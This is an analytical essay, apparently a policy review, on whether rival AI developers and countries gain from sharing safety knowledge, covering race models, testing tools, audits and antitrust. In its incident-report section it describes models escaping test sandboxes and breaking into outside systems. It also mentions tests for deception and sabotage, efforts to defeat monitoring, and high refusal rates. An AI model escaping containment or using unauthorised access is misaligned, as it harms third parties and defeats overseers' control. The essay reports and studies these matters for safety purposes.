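| Speed of safety progress | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both are equilibria | Only pacing is an equilibrium |
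|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Danger below 0.5 | Danger from 0.5 to 1 | Danger above 1 |
| 0.9 | Danger below 0.1 | Danger from 0.1 to 0.2 | Danger above 0.2 |

For example, when danger is 0.3, the firms race if safety advances at a speed of 0.5 and pace if it advances at 0.9. A firm that paces gives up the difference between full speed and the speed of safety, so both firms give up less by pacing when safety advances faster.

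Two firms can end up racing even when both would rather pace. If safety advances at 0.5 and the danger is 0.7, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing forever 0.37, in units of its initial profit. But if each expects the other to race, it races too, because a firm that slows down gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. This happens for small enough dangers when the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

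Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems. A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems.

In this model the firms share a danger, but there is no cost spillover because neither firm's effort moves the threshold. The model still gives some reason to expect that safety knowledge would help if rivals produced and shared it. It leaves out the cost of producing that knowledge, and therefore also omits each firm's temptation to leave the work to the other.

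### Learning from a rival's launch

A developer can also learn about its own product by watching what happens to a rival's, because developers build their systems in similar ways. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can launch now or wait one period and run private tests in the meantime. A launch shows whether the product is safe and gives some information about the other firm's product. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. A firm that launches early and safely keeps more than half the market.

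Competition can lead firms to launch too early or too late, as this hypothetical example shows. Two products are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product earns $100 million per period for the whole market, an unsafe one costs $300 million, and a firm that launches alone and safely keeps 80% of the market afterwards.

| One firm's expected profit ($ million) | 26% chance of being unsafe, tests reveal everything | 38% chance of being unsafe, tests reveal nothing |
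|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 37 | 0 |
| It launches early and the rival waits | 55 | −2 |
| It waits and the rival launches early | 15 | 12 |
| Both launch early | 35 | 5 |

When tests reveal everything, each firm launches early whatever the other does, and both get a payoff of 35 instead of the 37 they would get if both waited. When tests reveal nothing, each firm waits whatever the other does, hoping to learn from its rival, and both get 0 instead of the 5 they would get if both launched early. Waiting may still be better for the public in that case, because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm bears only part of the harm from an unsafe product.

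They find that firms rush when the chance of an unsafe product is fairly low, wait longer than is best for the firms themselves when it is higher, and stay out, which is jointly best, when it is higher still. Firms are more likely to rush when their products are more alike, because an early launch takes customers only from a rival that also has a safe product, and similar products are more likely to both be safe.

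A rival's launch creates an information spillover here because it lowers the cost of finding out whether a product is safe, but this spillover comes from taking a risk rather than from safety work. Each firm keeps its test results private. If firms published them, one firm's testing would reduce the amount the other had to do, which would be a true cost spillover.

### A pause by one country or both

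Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model of labs to two countries. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and to 27% if both countries do. These figures depend on several assumptions:

- On its own at full speed, the leader would take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, like the racing labs above. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
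- The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this source dries up as it gets closer.
- Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause.
- A country that pauses keeps doing safety research, and what it learns makes all its later systems safer. The follower learns half as fast as the leader.
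- All danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because its AI can protect against the other's.

The last assumption matters most. The table shows what happens if the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends when both have finished |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
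| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the more favourable assumption, the leader gets almost the whole benefit of a 12-month pause by pausing alone. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, since the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than a year.

Gan also tries a version in which the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This is a cost spillover because the follower gets safety knowledge without having to develop it. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe when both countries' AI stays dangerous until they finish.

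| | No safety knowledge spreads | Half of the leader's safety progress spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 99% | 94% |
| Leader makes its longest safe pause (12 months) | 94% | 47% |
| Leader develops slowly throughout and does more safety research | 90% | 35% |

The spillover makes a difference of 5 percentage points in a race and about 50 when the leader slows down. A leader that slows down has more safety knowledge to share, and more time to share it before the follower reaches the most dangerous stage.

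However, the follower's speed and safety research follow fixed paths in these simulations. The follower cannot respond to shared safety knowledge by racing harder or doing less safety research itself, so the figures probably overstate the benefits of sharing.

Safety research can also help a joint pause last. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement would catch up, and the more monitoring it would take to deter that. In Gan's example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes safer and worth more to both, and the agreement can last about 25 months. Both figures are based on illustrative payoffs.

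### Cheaper safety spent on speed

The main objection to sharing safety knowledge is that a developer may use it to go faster. Suppose the risk of an accident is speed divided by safety. If safety doubles and speed stays the same, the risk halves. If speed rises by half, the risk falls by only 25%. If speed also doubles, the risk is unchanged, and if speed more than doubles, the risk rises. The nuclear example above has the same structure, with the number of weapons on alert in place of speed.

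*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how this could happen between two states racing for a decisive technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable but safer version, or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Knowledge grows by chance, and a state that masters the technology can use it safely.

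In their low-enmity example, one state starts ahead and the less capable version always carries a 5% risk. The table shows the effect of making the most capable version safer. The last column follows from their numbers.

| Risk from the most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait while one is ahead; use the less capable version if they draw level | 4% |
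| 16% | Always use the most capable version they can build | 17% |
| 5% | Always use the most capable version they can build | 5% |

Cutting the risk from 22% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because the states stop waiting. Even at 5%, the race is slightly more dangerous than at 22%. The jump is so large because states choose among only a few versions, and a model with a continuous choice would probably give a smoother result. The example also compares the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, which rivals may not reach.

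Stafford and colleagues find that enmity makes this reversal less of a problem. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already, so they have less room to respond to better safety by taking more risk. Sharing safety knowledge may therefore help most between the rivals least inclined to share, and could backfire between moderate rivals who still have room to take more risk.

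A subsidy for computing power poses a similar problem, because a developer can spend it on safety or on performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe the two uses as

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer quadruples the computing power it uses for safety and for performance. Its performance doubles. Its safety would also double, but the higher performance divides it by 2^θ, so safety rises by 41% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 29% if θ is 1.5.

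Jensen and colleagues solve the race between developers numerically and find the same threshold. When identical developers all pay less for computing power, safety falls if θ is greater than α/β and rises if θ is smaller.

A moderate subsidy for only one developer can do harm, because its rivals stay close enough to compete and may cut corners. A very large subsidy can do good, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result requires the favoured developer to care only about winning, since one that also wants to build powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep spending on performance. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them.

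Unlike subsidising a rival's computing power, giving it safety knowledge would raise A, which reduces the computing power needed for a given level of safety but not for a given level of performance. The rival could still move computing power from safety to performance, but it would lose some of the extra safety. Jensen and colleagues keep A fixed, so their results do not show how much computing power it would move.

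### Sharing technology with a rival that leaves the race

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a leader that shares part of its technology with a laggard on the condition that the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, two states do research that brings small advances and may at any point produce a breakthrough that decides the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The states can agree that the leader will hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently.

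The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and it does not repeat the leader's accidents because the leader has already tested what it shares.

The agreement works only if both sides prefer it to a race, and whether they do depends on the size of the leader's lead. In one example with high stakes, they agree when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its technology because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. But when the benefits of ordinary advances are small, a large lead prevents a race because a distant laggard gives up or accepts the agreement.

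The leader could offer the laggard money instead of technology to stop its research, but such a deal can fail. Once it stops, the laggard falls further behind, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will not stop. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find that an agreement is sometimes possible even if the leader cannot detect secret research by the laggard. The laggard may not want to cheat if the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm.

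They compare the agreement to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. American and Soviet negotiators first wanted only to stop the spread of weapons. They added promises to share civilian technology after other countries, including some that could have built weapons within a decade, objected to giving up the option for nothing. The treaty's record supports the comparison only in part. Some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Another difference is that the nuclear powers already had the weapon, whereas AI rivals would have to agree before anyone knew what the breakthrough was.

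This model has both a shared danger and a cost spillover, since the leader's research lets the laggard spend less and have fewer accidents. But the spillover lowers the cost of more capable AI, and neither state chooses how much to spend on safety. The shared technology also replaces the laggard's own research. That helps here because the research causes the danger, though it would be harmful if the research reduced the danger.

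Gan's model of labs includes a more extreme form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capability. No lab can then get ahead, so the labs slow down to the pace a common rule would set. Real labs fall short of this because they publish late and keep some of their work private. Published discoveries also reach foreign rivals that may not publish their own.

### What a model with both effects would need

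A developer's accident can harm its rivals in all of these models except that of Choi and colleagues, where each firm pays only for its own unsafe product. The table shows the other spillovers between rivals.

| Model | Does a rival's safety effort make safety cheaper? | What else spreads between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Nothing |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No | Nothing |
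| Gan, on labs | No | Discoveries about capability, if every lab publishes them |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No, it improves for both without their effort | Nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | No | News of whether a launch was safe |
| Gan, on countries | Yes, in one version, but effort is fixed | Ideas about capability |
| Stafford and colleagues | No | Nothing |
| Jensen and colleagues | No, an outsider makes computing power cheaper | Nothing |
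| Stafford and Trager | No safety effort to choose | Technology the leader has tested |

None of these models lets developers choose both speed and safety effort and also has each developer's safety work lower the other's costs. An example shows why that combination matters. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their total speed. Each lab raises the chance of a disaster by its speed divided by its safety knowledge, in percentage points, and a disaster destroys the prize. A lab's safety knowledge is its own safety effort plus a fraction λ of the other's. Safety effort costs 12.5 per unit, and speed costs nothing.

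| Per lab | No sharing (λ = 0) | Full sharing (λ = 1) | Full sharing, speed limited to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Safety knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Speed | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Chance of disaster (both labs together) | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Expected gain | 12.5 | 12.5 | 23.5 |

Sharing doubles each lab's safety knowledge, and the labs respond by doubling their speed. The chance of disaster stays at 50%, and neither lab gains anything.

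A speed limit of 25 has no effect without sharing, because the labs already choose that speed. With full sharing, the same limit cuts the chance of disaster to 35% and nearly doubles what each lab expects to gain. Each lab still free-rides on the other's safety work and does only 0.71 units. If the labs also agreed on safety effort, each would do 1 unit, the chance of disaster would fall to 25%, and each would expect to gain 25.

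In these models, the labs use the whole benefit to go faster because danger is the only thing that holds them back. If going faster were also expensive, or if the labs were short of chips, they would keep some of the extra safety even without an agreement. How much they would keep is an empirical question that neither these models nor the laboratory race described earlier can settle.

The example also treats λ as given. For real developers, it depends on what they publish and whether their rivals can use it.

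## AI safety work that rivals can reuse

AI developers publish some of their safety work and keep the rest to themselves. A rival saves more when it has less left to do after reading or downloading the published part. The table sorts five kinds of safety work, roughly from easiest to hardest to reuse.

| Safety work | What a rival can take | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open testing software | A working program | Run it on its own models |
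| Published training method | The recipe | Gather data and train its own model |
| Incident report | A fault to look for | Search its own records and fix what it finds |
| Test results for one company's model | News of a weakness | Check whether its own models share it |
| Safeguards built into one company's systems | The general idea | Build its own |

### Open testing software

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or deceive its users. They need software that gives the model tasks, confines it to a sealed environment and scores what it does. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its program, Inspect, for anyone to use, and more than 200 ready-made tests now come with it. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook describing the rest of its set-up, including how it runs untrusted code and controls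 spending. The playbook says every team attempting serious tests had been building such systems from scratch.

The best evidence of a saving is *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. In it, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, explains why it replaced its own program with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that "would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure environments for testing AI agents. The drawbacks it listed were new bugs, less control over the design and weeks of work to convert its old tests. AISI quotes the phrase about months without mentioning that it referred to future features. AISI, Apollo and the developers discussed below all describe benefits from shared safety work, but none reports a measured saving in time or money, so the size of the cost spillover is unknown.

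Inspect saves a team the fixed cost of building its own testing software. A team that would have built its own is better off, but this gives it no reason to run more tests, just as the free sea-floor survey gave a country no reason to buy more buoys. For a team that could not otherwise afford to start, the saving may make testing possible. Other savings recur with each test. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used different software, and a common program removes that work. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that saves computing power by ending a test once the result is precise enough.

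Users have improved the Inspect software in return. More than 240 people have contributed code to it, and METR, another organisation that tests AI models, has built an open platform on top of it. AISI's effort therefore led others to do more, although they are its partners rather than its rivals.

Developers also give testing tools away. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model probes another for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests, and a third model scores the conversations. It has used Petri on all its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and test results for newer models. Petri is a major part of AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

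AISI is a government body, so its use of Petri does not show that a competing developer would rely on Anthropic's software. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. If rivals distrust a tool because a competitor controls it, the transfer could raise the spillover share without a change to the code.

### Training methods that also improve the product

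Rivals have reused training methods more clearly than testing tools. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the model for the kind of answer they prefer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that developers have refined this method extensively and still rely on it. Trout traces it to a 2017 paper and cites two later developments, one that Anthropic published in 2022 and one that OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers, published in December 2024.

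The method also makes models more useful. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of a safety technique that improves performance. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call this link the entanglement of safety and capability. They write that some safety measures may advance capability, while others may require advanced capability before anyone can use them. If a leader shares a measure that advances capability, it helps its rival compete. A measure that requires advanced capability is of little use to a lagging rival unless the leader shares the capability too.

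Entanglement encourages developers to do safety work but discourages them from sharing it. Trout's example is hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. A developer that solved this problem would win customers, so it has good reason to pay for the research and to keep the result to itself. Research on rare catastrophes wins few customers, so a developer has little commercial reason to do it, though it would lose little by sharing it.

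Trout suspects that spillovers and high upfront costs lead developers to do too little exploratory safety research. The evidence for underinvestment is indirect. In one survey, 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should get more or much more priority. This is consistent with free-riding, but also with a race in which developers neglect safety for other reasons. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, perhaps through an insurer that the developers own jointly. The insurer would pay for safety research for all of them, so no developer could leave the cost to the others. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concedes that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' products.

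### Incident reports

In July 2026 one developer's report of an accident led a rival to look for accidents of its own. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of its own tests, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the following day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

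OpenAI's disclosure clearly increased Anthropic's effort, but it is less clear whether it did this by lowering Anthropic's costs. The disclosure made a search more worthwhile by suggesting that other developers might have the same problem. It may also have made the search easier, because Anthropic knew to look for models that had reached the internet. Only this second effect would be a cost spillover. Anthropic may also have wanted to find and announce any incidents before someone else did.

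The repair was harder for other developers to reuse than the warning. OpenAI's models had exploited a hidden flaw, while Claude had used an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, did not know was open, so fixing OpenAI's flaw would not have closed that connection. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. AISI later disclosed an incident in its own cybersecurity tests, and in October 2026 it described how it had made its test environment more secure.

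Contractors can also spread lessons between clients. Irregular has worked with both AISI and Anthropic, so after correcting a mistake for one client, it can make the same correction for others. A mistake it overlooks could also affect several clients.

### Test results and company safeguards

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in hallucination tests, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models refused less often and made more false statements. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, in which o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users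 with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks.

Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models and improved its testing tools. OpenAI says it valued the unusual scenarios in Anthropic's tests, but that the weaknesses they revealed generally matched problems it was already working on. Such confirmation is useful, though it probably saves little work.

The exercise also showed why tests do not transfer perfectly. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which its testers had pushed OpenAI's own models into breaking their instructions. Claude did well, but OpenAI had expected this because the conversations targeted weaknesses in its own models, and Claude may have others. Anthropic had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's testing software did not work well with that model's interface. OpenAI concluded that shared software and standards would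 make such exercises easier to repeat, so open programs like Inspect may also reduce the cost of testing a rival's model.

Governments have begun to share the work of testing AI. AISI reports a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025 and a meeting of an international network of institutes in Seoul in July 2026 to develop common practices. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at cyberattacks. Two institutes that test a model together can each avoid paying for a full assessment. However, the two governments are allies, and the assessment does not lower the Chinese developer's cost of making Kimi K3 safe.

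Safeguards outside the model are the hardest to reuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some of the filters on their systems for the 2025 exercise, so the results describe the models rather than the products customers use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the 2026 incidents. A rival can take this as evidence that such safeguards work, but it has to build its own to fit its software and customers. Outsiders who examine several companies can pass on more general lessons. In July 2026, for instance, AISI published what it had learned from trying to defeat the internal monitoring systems of leading AI companies.

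### What rivals could share safely

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research rival countries could do together without harming themselves. They consider four dangers: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. The table gives an example and a leading concern for each area they assess.

| Area | Example | Leading concern |
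|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | A partner could hide a weakness in the method, or inspectors could learn about a data centre's security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries could shape the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner could use them to build more capable AI |
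| Evaluation | Tests of dangerous abilities | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also be used to improve it |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation. The boundaries are not strict. Sharing testing software such as Inspect probably reveals no secrets, although it counts as infrastructure, and tests for biased answers are much less sensitive than tests of cyberattack skills. Their example of a technique that does spread capability is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' performance on many tasks.

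The safest areas to share may not save rivals much safety work. Protocols are safe to share largely because they record what all the parties already know, so a rival learns little from them. Verification makes it cheaper to check that others are keeping an agreement, which in Gan's model helps determine how long a joint pause can last, but it does less to reduce the cost of making a model safe. Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ranking cannot show whether the larger savings from sharing evaluation methods would justify the risk.

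### Secrecy and antitrust law

Much safety research never reaches rivals. Bowman and colleagues say that a significant share of the work on testing models' behaviour happens inside companies, which either do not publish it or publish it after long delays.

Outside assessors can see some of this work, but companies limit what the assessors publish. In November 2026 METR released an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. By then METR staff had access to Anthropic much like employees have, and OpenAI had agreed to admit METR and three other groups as assessors. Assessors who work inside two rival companies could carry general lessons between them, but both can redact confidential details from what the assessors publish.

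Antitrust law may also discourage sharing. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation can deter developers even from cooperation that the law allows. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what was permitted. That December, the US antitrust agencies instead withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

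Felstead (2026) replies in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that lawmakers and regulators can solve the problem with tools they already have. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research against its harms, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. A 2015 law exempts companies that share information about cyber threats from antitrust liability, and Congress could add a similar exemption for AI risks. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a collaboration in advance.

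However, the research act excludes agreements to restrict output, and a joint pause could count as one. American law therefore makes it easier for developers to share safety knowledge than to agree to limit the pace of development. Without such a limit, they may respond to cheaper safety by moving faster. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit, and undergo outside review.

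It is hard to tell how much antitrust law has held developers back from cooperating on safety. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models because they feared regulators, but both also had commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from a competitor. The law has not prevented all sharing. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to exchange safety information, though few details are public.

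### Competition for people and computing power

Developers can raise each other's safety costs as well as lower them, because they hire from the same small pool of researchers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* mentions pay packages of $100 million for top researchers. Such figures are weak evidence of what safety specialists earn. But many safety researchers could work on capability instead, so higher pay for capability work probably makes them more expensive to keep. Most of this pressure comes from the race for capability, and it counts as a cost spillover only when developers bid against each other for safety staff.

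Rivals' demand for chips may also raise the cost of safety work. AISI found that AI agents show different abilities when testers allow them more computing power, so a cheap test can understate a danger. Thorough tests need more computing power and cost more. How much rivals' demand adds to that cost is unknown.

Safety work could become more or less expensive overall. Suppose competition for safety researchers raises their pay by 10%, while shared software reduces the time they need for a project by 10%. The project then costs 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as much as before, a fall of 1%. If the software saved only 5% of their time, the project would cost 4.5% more. To find out which happens in practice, someone would have to measure both effects in the same companies.

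### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers already do some safety work together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most such papers have no foreign co-author.

The two governments have done much less. At their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed after the May talks without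 another official round.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and in July Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two countries were planning talks for September. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warned that past efforts had turned into exchanges of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

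None of these announcements commits the two countries to shared safety research. The incident channel comes closest, since Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The channel's value will depend on whether each government reports accidents in enough detail for the other country to look for the same fault.

The Carnegie Endowment advises against easing controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. More chips would help China build more capable AI. An exchange of safety research would not have to include chips, and the United States may now have more to gain from one than it did in 2024, because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks.
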